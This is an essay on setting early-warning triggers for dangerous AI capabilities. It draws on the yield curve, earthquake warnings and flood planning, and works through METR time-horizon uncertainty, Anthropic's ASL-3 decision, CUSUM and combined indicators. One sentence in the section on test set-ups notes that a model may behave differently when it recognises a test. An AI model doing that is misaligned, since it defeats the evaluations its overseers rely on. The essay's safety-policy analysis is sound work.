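The best-known real example is the US yield curve, which shows the interest rates on government debt of different lengths. Lenders normally get a higher rate for ten years than for three months. When the three-month rate is higher, the curve is inverted, which economists have long treated as a sign that a recession is coming. According to one theory in *Why the Treasury yield curve is important* (Phillips, 2026), an inversion slows the economy because banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones. The inversion removes their profit on new loans, so they lend less.

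The first six leads in the table come from Anderson (2006), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The dates for 2007 come from Third Way's *The Yield Curve*, and those for 2020 come from the Cleveland Fed's *Yield Curve and Predicted GDP Growth*.

| Curve inverted | Recession began | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| June 1969 | December 1969 | 6 months |
| June 1973 | November 1973 | 5 months |
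| November 1978 | January 1980 | 14 months |
| October 1980 | July 1981 | 9 months |
| November 1989 | July 1990 | 8 months |
| July 2000 | March 2001 | 8 months |
| August 2006 | December 2007 | 16 months |
| May 2019 | March 2020 | 10 months |
| November 2022 | No recession followed | – |

The average lead is 9.5 months, but a government that needed nine months to prepare would have been late for four of the eight recessions and only just in time for a fifth.

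Even these figures depend on which inversion one counts. The curve also inverted briefly in December 1968 and April 1969. Counting from those months would give leads of 12 or 8 months for the 1969 recession instead of 6. A one-month inversion of only 0.04 percentage points in November 1974 came 62 months before the next recession. Anderson counts every inversion separately and concludes that they predict about twice as many recessions as occur, while Phillips finds no false alarms between 1969 and 2020.

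The choice of interest rates also affects how much warning the indicator gives. According to the economics blog Econbrowser, the gap between the ten-year and two-year rates gave 19, 13 and 22 months' warning of the recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2007. A response that takes nine months would have been in time for all three. But Phillips describes the gap between the ten-year and three-month rates as more accurate, so a government that switched to the two-year rate for the extra time would probably get more false alarms.

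An indicator can also return to normal before the danger arrives. Anderson points out that before the recessions of 1990 and 2001, the central bank cut short-term rates and the yield curve inversion ended. Anyone who stopped preparing at that point would have stopped too soon.

The inversion that began in November 2022 lasted until 2025, and by April 2024 it had already outlasted every lead time in the table. The San Francisco Fed's *Economic Forecasts with the Yield Curve* gives lead times of 6 to 24 months since 1955, so a cautious government might have waited until November 2024 before calling the warning false. Two years is a long time to keep up an expensive response, so a trigger needs a rule for when the response ends. People should agree on that rule before the warning, when nobody is tired of waiting yet.

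Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026) describes how the economists Menzie Chinn and Laurent Ferrara tried to explain the false alarm. When they added the debt service ratio, one of the two best indicators of banking crises, the warning for 2024 disappeared. The share of the variation that their equation explained rose from 0.26 to 0.57. The result is more convincing because it held when they used only data from before 2020, though they were looking for an explanation after the prediction had failed. That version of the equation did not predict the 2020 recession. In May 2019, bond traders could hardly have foreseen a pandemic, so one of the yield curve's eight successes was probably luck.

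### A safety margin for an indicator that doubles

Recessions don't follow a schedule, but some measures of AI ability have grown steadily enough for a developer to calculate how early the trigger should be. If an indicator doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) in T months. A developer that needs T months in total, including the interval between tests and the time to decide, wants the indicator to reach the dangerous level no sooner than T months after the trigger:

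trigger × 2^(T/D) = dangerous level

trigger = dangerous level × 2^(−T/D)

With T = 9 and D = 4, there are 2.25 doublings between the trigger and the danger, so the trigger should be set at 21% of the dangerous level. For example, a developer that believes a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of human work, should start to respond at about 34 hours. Waiting until 80 hours would leave only one doubling, or four months, before the danger.

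If the doubling time falls to three months, the same 2.25 doublings take 6.75 months, and the nine-month response finishes more than two months late. The trigger should have been at 12.5%, or 20 hours. A trigger's warning time shrinks in proportion to the doubling time.

Overestimating the dangerous level also leaves less time to respond. If models become dangerous at 80 hours rather than 160, the developer loses one doubling time, or four of its nine months.

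The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by points rather than doubling, so it needs a different calculation. Epoch AI scores o1, from December 2024, at about 142 and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, at about 154, a rise of a little over one point a month. At that pace, a nine-month response needs a trigger about 10 points below the dangerous score, or about 20 points below if the pace doubled.

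### When the pace changes

Such changes of pace have already happened. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about METR's 2026 update, gives a revised figure of about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about three months for 2025 alone. A developer that trusted the original estimate and needed nine months to respond would have set its trigger at 41% of the dangerous level. The last column shows how much time it would actually have had.

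| True doubling time | Right trigger for a nine-month response | Time given by a trigger at 41% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 41% | 9 months |
| 4 months | 21% | 5.1 months |
| 3 months | 12.5% | 3.9 months |

The developer could not simply have waited for a better estimate. METR mentioned in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points to support this. The faster trend was well over a year old by the time the update confirmed it. Anyone who waits for firm evidence of an acceleration will use an outdated doubling time for much of the wait.

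Epoch AI found a similar change in its own index, the ECI. The best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two, with the faster growth starting in April 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40%, starting in October 2024. Progress on both measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, but the size of the change is less certain. An acceleration of 40% would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months, rather than three or four, which would put the trigger at 29%.

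There are also reasons to doubt the fastest estimates. METR's tasks mainly involve coding, which AI companies concentrate on. Readers of the blog post pointed out that the time horizon at an 80% success rate seems to be growing at its earlier rate again after a burst of faster growth. They also noted that some METR staff suspect noise in the recent 50% figures. The post itself predicts a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once companies can no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly.

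If a developer assumes a doubling time of three months and the true figure is seven, its trigger at 12.5% gives 21 months of warning, and the developer pays for a year of protection it doesn't need yet. If it assumes seven months and the true figure is three, it is unprotected for about five months. For dangers such as a catastrophic cyberattack, the second mistake is much worse, so the developer should use a doubling time near the short end of the plausible range unless the protection is extremely expensive.

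AI capabilities also rise in jumps, with each new model. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend. A trigger might be set to give nine months' warning of a dangerous capability. If one model fell just short of that trigger and the next jumped seven months ahead of trend, only two months would be left to respond.

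Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. But outsiders who converted its score to Epoch AI's public scale found it roughly on trend. A developer that watched only the public index might therefore have seen nothing unusual while hacking ability rose sharply.

Todd thinks the most likely explanations are chance or an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic could not keep repeating. If either is right, the estimated doubling time doesn't need to be shortened, but the trigger should still leave room for another jump, since one is enough to make a response late. Adding seven months to the nine gives T = 16. The trigger then belongs at about 6% of the dangerous level if the doubling time is four months, and at 2.5% if it is three.

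### The price of an earlier warning

A trigger at 2.5% of the dangerous level leaves plenty of time, but at that point nobody can be sure what they are preparing for. Engineers who design earthquake warnings face the same difficulty on a scale of seconds. Their systems detect an earthquake that has already begun and send an alert, which travels much faster than the shaking.

In *The limits of earthquake early warning* (2018), Minson, Meier and colleagues calculated how much warning an ideal system with no delays of its own could give. They assumed that nobody can tell from the start of an earthquake how large it will become. A large earthquake takes time to grow as the break spreads along the fault. Someone who wants an alert only when strong shaking is coming has to wait for that growth, and the shaking may arrive first.

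As a simplified example, suppose a fault starts to break 90 kilometres from a city, and both the break and the shaking travel at 3 kilometres per second. The shaking reaches the city after 30 seconds. A train driver who acts on the first sign of an earthquake has almost all of that time to slow down. A factory manager who waits until the break is 60 kilometres long, to be sure the earthquake is big, has 10 seconds left.

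Minson and colleagues found that people who are willing to act when only weak shaking is expected get longer and more reliable warnings than those who wait for strong shaking. But most earthquakes stay small, so a train driver who uses this approach will often slow down unnecessarily. That is acceptable if the train is only a few minutes late, but most factories could not shut down for a day each time.

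If OpenAI had waited to be sure that Astra was at the Critical level, employees and automated agents would have kept working with the model under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

Most fault ruptures stop before they become dangerous earthquakes, but AI capabilities have kept rising. An early warning about an AI capability is therefore more likely to be premature than wrong, which favours setting triggers early. Premature warnings still have drawbacks. A company that hires a security team a year too soon pays it for that year, and may find that the team prepared for the wrong kind of model. People may also tire of an alert that lasts for many months, as they seem to have done in Ukraine.

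### Responding in stages

A developer can get much of the benefit of an early warning without the full expense by splitting the response into stages. Flood planners do this because they don't know how fast the sea will rise. One example is the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* plan (2012), which covers London's flood defences for the rest of the century. The agency maintains and improves the existing defences and monitors the sea level, rather than committing at once to an enormous new barrier. To find the latest safe date for each decision, it works backwards from the time when a larger defence would be needed.

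Suppose a coastal town's walls can cope with another 60 centimetres of sea-level rise. A new barrier would take 15 years: three to buy the land, four to design it and eight to build it. If the sea rises by a centimetre a year and the town commits to all three stages at once, it must do so by the time the sea has risen 45 centimetres. But the town could buy the land and finish the design early, for a small part of the total cost, and sell the land later if the sea stopped rising. It could then wait until 52 centimetres to decide whether to build, which gives it seven more years to find out whether it needs the barrier. If the sea starts to rise by two centimetres a year, the town must begin building at 44 centimetres, but the land and design will be ready.

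An AI developer can apply the safety-margin formula separately to each stage. In this hypothetical plan, the first stage starts seven months before the main response, to allow for a jump like the one with Mythos.

| Response | Total time needed | Trigger if doubling takes 4 months | Trigger if doubling takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test more often, recruit evaluators, draw up security plans | 16 months | 6% | 2.5% |
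| Build the stronger security and safeguards | 9 months | 21% | 12.5% |
| Restrict who can use the model | 2 months | 71% | 63% |
| Pause training | 2 weeks | 92% | 89% |

The early steps are fairly cheap and easy to reverse, so they are worth taking even when the danger is quite unlikely. They also shorten the later steps. A developer that already has its plans and evaluators might build the safeguards in seven months instead of nine, and could then wait until 30% before spending the money.

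A pause is the most expensive response, but also one of the fastest. A company can stop a training run within days, so in principle it can wait to do so until the danger is close. It has to start the slower safeguards earlier, even though they cost less.

However, a trigger at 92% is safe only if ability rises in small steps. With a doubling time of four months, a jump equal to seven months of progress would take the next model from 30% of the dangerous level to 100%, past the last two triggers. A developer whose best model is above 30% should therefore decide whether to pause before it starts the next large training run. If the stronger safeguards aren't ready, it could delay the run or limit its size. Deciding this early makes a pause far more likely to be a false alarm, but otherwise the developer may discover that a model is dangerous only after training it.

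The plan also needs rules for lifting restrictions and returning to an earlier stage. An indicator of ability seldom falls, so the developer can't wait for a lower reading as a flood authority would. It could lift a restriction once the safeguards pass an agreed test, or if a full evaluation shows that the dangerous level of ability is higher than people thought. Without such a rule, each stage may last as long as the yield curve's last inversion, and executives will become more reluctant to begin the next one.

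### Buffers in AI safety frameworks

AI companies built gaps of this kind into their early frameworks but measured them in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's framework called for new tests after every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's after every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's after every sixfold increase.

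*METR Time Horizons* estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that pace, it doubles in 3.6 months, quadruples in about 7 months and grows sixfold in about 9 months. A developer that tested only at sixfold intervals could use up a nine-month lead time before seeing the result. Compute-based intervals still have one advantage over fixed dates, because tests come more often when effective compute grows faster.

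Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, combined its fourfold interval between tests with a sixfold safety buffer. It aimed for tests that would give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model would be just short of the warning level at one test and the next test would come after a fourfold increase, leaving only a 1.5-fold increase before the dangerous level. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that takes about two months. In the last part of a 100-day training run that uses compute at a steady rate, it takes 33 days.

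One or two months is enough to make a decision, but probably not to build strong security from scratch. The buffer therefore depended on Anthropic's promise to pause if its protections weren't ready. Now that Anthropic no longer promises to pause unilaterally, a buffer that short would be enough only if the safeguards were already well under way.

More recent frameworks rely on levels rather than a fixed multiple of compute. OpenAI's High level is in effect an early warning for its Critical level, because the company says slow investments in security should be well advanced by the time a model reaches High. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in a voluntary framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. The framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red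 lines" for unacceptable risk. When a model approaches a yellow line, the developer should add protections and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on development or release.

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends the same separation for a possible US government project to build human-level AI. Technical staff should have to report an ability while there is still a "significant buffer" before the level at which work must stop. They should also report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever effective compute has grown by a set amount. The quarterly report would catch an improvement that needed no extra compute, and the compute rule would catch a large training run that began and ended between quarterly reports.

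A yellow line is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond before the red line is reached, and how much time it leaves depends on the pace of progress. A yellow line set at half the red line gives seven months of warning if the indicator doubles every seven months, but only three if it doubles every three. A response that takes six months would be in time at the slower pace and three months late at the faster one.

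The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to addressing time directly. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers following the code should define risk tiers based on measurable abilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might pass the highest tier. The code also provides for lighter tests between full evaluations, at trigger points based on training compute, stages of development or the number of people with access. If a developer publishes an estimated date, a regulator can compare the time remaining with the time the safeguards will take. The developer would have to revise the date whenever the pace of progress changed, because a nine-month forecast based on a doubling time of four months shrinks to less than seven months if the doubling time falls to three.

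## Acting on noisy readings and on several indicators at once

METR (2026) warns that its time horizon estimates have typically been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, and by more for the newest models. Lee points out that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If a developer had set a trigger at 40 hours, the model would probably have been well short of it, but the developer could not have used the test to rule out that the model had already passed it.

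### Three rules for an uncertain reading

The developer can avoid an argument over such a reading by choosing a rule in advance.

| Rule | Act when | Opus 4.6 and a 40-hour trigger | Error it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | the central estimate is above the trigger | 12 is below 40, so wait | Neither, if readings are as likely to be too high as too low |
| Proof | the whole interval is above the trigger | 5 is below 40, so wait | Missed warnings |
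| Precaution | any of the interval is above the trigger | 66 is above 40, so act | False alarms |

Each rule implies a judgment about how bad a missed warning is compared with a false alarm. If the interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value and a 2.5% chance of missing it on each side, the precaution rule means acting once the chance of a crossing reaches 2.5%. Under the cost rule, that threshold implies that a missed warning is 39 times as bad as a false alarm. The proof rule requires a chance of 97.5%, which implies that a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a missed warning. For Opus 4.6, the interval implies a chance of roughly 8% that the true horizon was above 40 hours. Given that chance, a developer should have acted if it thought a miss was 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but waited if it thought a miss was only five times as bad.

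The precaution rule also makes a developer with a poor test act sooner. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the estimate, so a developer with equally uncertain readings would act once the estimate reached 7.3 hours. If the top were only 2.3 times the estimate, the developer could wait until 17 hours, which is five months later if the horizon doubles every four months. Under the proof rule, a poor test lets the developer wait longer, possibly forever. Nobody could use METR's test to prove that a model had passed 40 hours, because the test has no task longer than 30 hours. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has also carried a notice that readings above 16 hours are unreliable.

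### Why readings get worse near the top of a test

METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task falls smoothly as the task gets longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how sharply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate h.

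METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6. At that value, a model with a 12-hour horizon should complete 56% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 40-hour horizon should complete 72%. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the two models would differ by about five completed tasks. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

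The shape of the curve can lower a model's score when its performance improves. As an experiment, METR (2026) changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the few failures on those tasks made the best-fitting curve steeper.

The task lengths are uncertain too. People had completed only 5 of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated the lengths of the rest. It found that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Correcting for this noise might lower the figure for Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the size of the correction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the figure to about 7 hours. Most reasonable changes METR tried reduced the estimate, so 12 hours is more likely too high than too low as a measure of performance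 on these tasks.

Adding harder tasks reduces the uncertainty in an estimate for a while. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, and the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and the top of its interval was 5.5 times its estimate.

A test can also understate what a model can do, because the result depends on the software and instructions that the testers give it. When METR ran the same models on the same tasks in two software set-ups, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in the first and 78 in the second, and GPT-4o had 9 minutes and 6. Both models succeeded significantly more often in the first. An attacker with more time than METR might find a set-up that works even better. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. METR's interval allows for the choice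 of tasks and for luck in each attempt, but not for a poor set-up, so a developer using the precaution rule should extend the top of the interval further. The case for doing so is weaker if the developer cares about ordinary office work, since models do worse on messy tasks than on METR's tidy ones.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic used the precaution rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy required these protections for any model that had reached its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained that the policy also required them for a model it had not yet shown to be far enough below that threshold.

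In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The internet group's plans scored 25% on average, and the plans made with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable up to 2.8 times and significantly greater from 5 times. Opus 4 was below both thresholds, but Anthropic judged that it was too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger. This was sensible with such small groups, because if the internet group had averaged 22%, the same 63% would have been nearly 2.9 times as much.

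The upper figure may be impossible to reach, because five times the internet group's average of 25% is 125%. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* raises this problem and notes that Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores. If plans could score at most 100%, no model could have reached the upper figure, and a developer waiting for that proof would never have gotten it.

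Anthropic started preparing before it had these results. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was below the threshold but had improved on the biological tests, so the company decided to build the protections for its next model whether or not that model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), determining a model's status takes longer as models approach the threshold. A developer should therefore allow the most time for a decision when readings are near the threshold, even though it also has the least time left then.

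The protections were much less disruptive than a pause. They included filters that block a narrow range of weapons-related conversations and more than 100 security controls. Anthropic could also remove them if further study showed that the model didn't need them. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) still listed the Opus 4 family as the only models with the filters.

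Most of this comes from Anthropic's own account, and outsiders could not check much of the evidence. Epoch AI concluded that the existing tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. It still considered Anthropic's decision largely justified, because the tests could not rule out that possibility.

Anthropic weighed doubtful readings alongside its other results instead of acting on each one. For two long virology tasks, it regarded scores below 50% as safe, scores above 80% as a sign of danger, and scores in between as calling for more evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, scored 55% and about 64%. If Anthropic had applied a strict precaution rule to each test, Sonnet 4 would have received the stronger protections too. Anthropic decided that Sonnet 4 didn't need them after looking at all the results together, including a planning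 trial score only 1.7 times the internet group's.

### Testing again and again

A developer that tests every month has many chances to get a wrong answer. If a safe model has a 5% chance of falsely crossing the threshold in each test, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false crossing in twelve tests is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. By the same calculation, if a dangerous model has a 5% chance of looking safe in each test, a developer that keeps retesting until the model passes has a 46% chance of clearing it within twelve attempts.

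The developer could use a stricter cut-off. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole year, the developer would have to limit it to 0.43% on each test. If errors are normally distributed, that means raising the cut-off from 1.6 to 2.6 standard deviations above the safe level. A dangerous model two standard deviations above the safe level would then cross the cut-off in only 26% of tests, down from 64%.

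It is usually better to keep the cut-off and require two crossings in a row. This reduces the chance of a false alarm over the year from 46% to about 3%. If a dangerous model crosses in 80% of tests, the developer will need 2.8 tests on average to see two crossings in a row, compared with 1.25 to see one. With monthly tests, waiting for the second crossing shortens the lead time by about a month and a half.

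Requiring a high reading to persist across two tests works only if the tests' errors are independent. METR uses mostly the same tasks each time, so if those tasks happen to suit a particular model, the second result will probably be too high as well. A test with different tasks would be a better check.

Another remedy is to set a lower level for lifting an alarm than for raising it. Estimates of AI ability can fall even though the ability itself seldom does. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, about 14.5 hours, fell to 12 after METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026. A developer with a single level at 13 hours would have started its response in February and stopped it in March, although the model had not changed. If it had agreed to stop only below 8 hours, the response would have continued. The gap between the two levels should be at least as large as the usual error in a reading.

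### CUSUM, step by step

A developer who checks only whether readings cross a line will overlook a long run of slightly high ones. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, adds them up. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954, and factories use it to notice when a machine is drifting out of adjustment.

1. Decide what a normal reading is, and express each new reading x as the number of standard deviations above normal.
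2. Subtract an allowance k, so that ordinary fluctuations don't accumulate. The usual choice, and the default in JMP, a statistics program, is half of the shift one wants to detect.
3. Add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total passes a limit h.

In symbols, new total = max(0, old total + x − k).

AI ability is always rising, so a developer that compared each score with last year's average would soon get a meaningless alarm. It should compare scores with a forecast instead. CUSUM then detects changes in the pace of progress, which matter because faster progress than forecast makes a well-placed trigger fire too late. The developer also has to keep the forecast fixed for a while, because refitting it every month would build any acceleration into the forecast and hide it from CUSUM.

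In this made-up example, k is 0.5 and h is 4. From month 5, new models are about one standard deviation better than the forecast.

| Month | Reading (standard deviations above forecast) | Reading minus 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
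| 8 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.5: alarm |

No single reading reached two standard deviations. With these settings, false alarms occur about once every 340 readings on average, and a shift of one standard deviation takes about 8 readings to detect. A developer who judged each reading separately would need a cut-off of 2.75 standard deviations to get the same false-alarm rate, and would take about 25 readings to detect the same shift.

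Raising h makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. When false alarms are already rare, *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the delay as approximately

delay = ln(average number of readings before a false alarm) / D

D measures how much the readings differ before and after the change. For normally distributed readings, it is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. For a shift of one standard deviation, D is 0.5, so going from one false alarm per 100 readings to one per 1,000 adds ln(10) / 0.5, or about 4.6 readings, to the detection delay. For a shift of two standard deviations, D is 2 and the extra delay is about 1.2 readings.

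A developer with monthly readings would therefore lose nearly five months of lead time by making false alarms ten times rarer. That is not worthwhile, because one false alarm per 100 readings is already only one every eight years. With weekly readings, one per 100 means a false alarm about every two years, and the same reduction shortens lead time by only about a month.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 proof that no method can have a much shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM when false alarms are rare. But the proof assumes that the user knows how readings behave before and after the change. An AI developer has to guess both, and may have only a dozen readings from which to estimate the standard deviation. If its estimate is half the true value, ordinary noise will look twice as large as it should and will soon set off the alarm.

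### When two indicators disagree

Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 gave conflicting results. The model scored 83% on one of the long virology tasks, above the 80% threshold for concern. On a set of questions about biological weapons, it did better than experts on 17 out of 33, well short of the threshold of 27. It beat the expert average on a virology test with images, but so had Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If crossing the threshold on any one test had been enough to require the stronger protections, 3.7 Sonnet would have needed them too, but Opus 4 would not have received them if Anthropic had required a crossing on every test.

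This example uses two indicators with independent errors, each with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. If either can give the warning, the developer misses an event only when both miss it, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both must agree, a false alarm requires both to be wrong, which also happens 4% of the time. The last column assumes that events follow 5% of periods.

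| Warn when | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone signals | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| Either of two signals | 96% | 36% | 12% |
| Both signal | 64% | 4% | 46% |

A signal from either indicator could be enough to start an extra evaluation, while a developer might require both before it delays a release.

Banking data show that requiring both indicators can reduce false alarms without missing more events. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the debt service ratio became much more accurate when they also required property prices to have been far above trend at some point in the previous three years. They could then lower the cut-off for the debt service ratio from 1.8 percentage points above its average to 0.4. The hit rate stayed at about two thirds, while the share of quiet quarters with a false alarm fell from about 15% to 8%. Adding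 the same condition to the credit-to-GDP gap brought a smaller improvement, and the hit rate fell from 80% to 68%.

Property prices often fall before a crisis, and without the three-year allowance that fall would have ended the warning too soon. An AI developer has a similar problem when one indicator changes during pretraining and another changes only after the model is finished.

### Indicators that share their errors

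These gains shrink when both indicators tend to be wrong at the same time. The correlation in the table is between the two indicators' signals, measured separately for periods before events and for quiet periods.

| Correlation | Either signals: hits / false alarms | Both signal: hits / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% / 36% | 64% / 4% |
| 0.5 | 88% / 28% | 72% / 12% |
| 0.9 | 82% / 22% | 78% / 18% |

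At a correlation of 0.9, a warning that requires both indicators is right 18% of the time, hardly better than the 17% for one indicator alone.

AI benchmarks appear to be highly correlated. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, compared a score built from many benchmarks with METR's time horizons for 14 reasoning models, and found that the score accounted for 97.7% of the variation in time horizons. This is one person's analysis of a few models, and it probably exaggerates how closely the measures are related, since any two measures of ability will rise together while models are improving. The correlation that matters for a trigger is between the measures' errors, and nobody can calculate it without knowing how dangerous the models really are. Still, a developer that already has a composite score should not treat a high time horizon as independent confirmation.

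More benchmarks of the same kind won't help much. Averaging ten equally noisy benchmarks reduces the typical error by 68% if their errors are independent, but by only 26% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and by 5% if the correlation is 0.9. The developer would learn more from a second source that can go wrong in different ways, such as a trial with human volunteers or a record of what the model's users have tried to do. Property prices are a weak indicator of banking crises by themselves, but combining them with the debt service ratio improved predictions because they added information that the ratio lacked.

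### When a weighted score is better

A rule that counts how many indicators have crossed their cut-offs ignores how far each reading is from its cut-off. Two readings just below their cut-offs produce no warning, even though together they may be stronger evidence than one reading just above. A weighted score keeps this information by adding the readings together and giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

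Suppose the two independent indicators in the example have normally distributed readings, and the developer acts on their average. With the cut-off set to give a false-alarm rate of 4%, the average catches 74% of events, compared with 64% when both indicators must signal. At a false-alarm rate of 36%, it catches 98%, compared with 96% when a signal from either indicator is enough.

Averaging works when both indicators measure the same danger. If one measures hacking and the other biology, a model that is very dangerous in one field and harmless in the other can have an average too low to trigger action, so the developer should act when either indicator crosses its own cut-off. Averaging is also wrong when an attack requires every skill in a set, because great strength in one skill doesn't make up for the absence of another. In that case, the developer should act only when all the indicators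 cross their cut-offs.

A weighted score also changes when its components change. Anthropic calculated the AECI score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 11 evaluations, after using 25 for earlier models, and the other models' scores on its chart shifted slightly. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* uses these scores to estimate time horizons. With the new scores, its estimate for the older Opus 4.7 fell from 18.8 hours to 15.4, although the model had not changed. A trigger set at 17 hours would have been met with the old scores but not with the new ones. A developer should therefore fix the evaluations and their weights along with the cut-off. When it has to replace an evaluation, it should first calculate the old and new scores for a few models, then move the cut-off by the difference.

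## How reactions to the trigger change its accuracy

Unlike a river with a flood gauge, AI developers, bank traders and officials react to triggers, and their reactions can change the indicator, the event or the trigger itself. A developer that recalibrates its trigger without allowing for these effects can easily make it worse.

### Successful responses look like false alarms

Suppose a developer reviews 1,000 weeks of records in which its trigger gave 100 warnings. If nobody had responded, the event would have followed 40 of those warnings, and another 20 events would have come with no warning. But people did respond and prevented 30 of those 40 events.

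| | If nobody had responded | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings followed by the event | 40 of 100 (40%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Hit rate | 40 of 60 (67%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| False-alarm rate | 60 of 940 (6%) | 90 of 970 (9%) |

The indicator looks worse on every measure because the response worked. If the response had prevented all 40 events, the recorded hit rate would be zero.

Reactions to warnings make the simple check on whether a cut-off is too low unreliable. If a committee thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, more than 20% of its warnings should turn out to be right. If only 10% appear to be right, the committee may raise the cut-off, even though 40% would have been right had no one reacted.

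In the earlier worked example, where a miss was 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off was 0.72 and caught 78% of events. Suppose the response prevents three quarters of the events that would otherwise follow a warning. Above the cut-off, the recorded chance of an event is then only a quarter of what it would be without the response. A developer that retunes on this record will raise the cut-off to 1.75, which catches only 40% of events and increases the average harm from mistakes by 44%.

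The same bias can lead a committee to choose the wrong indicator. Suppose a second indicator signals before half of all events, whether or not the first one does, and nobody acts on it. It will have signalled before 15 of the 30 recorded events, a hit rate of 50%. The first indicator's true hit rate is 67%, but its recorded rate is 33%, so the committee may replace it with the second, weaker one.

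If the developer knows what share of events the response prevents, it can correct the record:

true hits = recorded hits / (1 − share prevented)

In the example, 10 / (1 − 0.75) gives the right answer, 40. But if the developer thought the response prevented only half of the events, it would get 20, and if it thought 90%, it would get 100 and conclude that every warning had been right. An error in the estimated share of events prevented therefore changes the result more when the response is more effective.

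It is safer to score the indicator against something the response can't prevent. The river town can count the nights when water reached the barriers rather than the streets. An AI developer can score its leading indicators against full evaluations, because better security doesn't change what a model can do. This doesn't test the link between ability and harm. Counting the requests that safeguards blocked would help a little, though some will have been harmless.

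Another approach is to estimate what would have happened if nobody had used the warning system. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) calls this a baseline prediction. Under certain conditions, a forecaster can re-estimate it by combining outcomes recorded while the system was in use with data from periods without it, and get about the same answer as before. A developer should therefore keep records from before it introduced its safeguards, since it can't collect them later.

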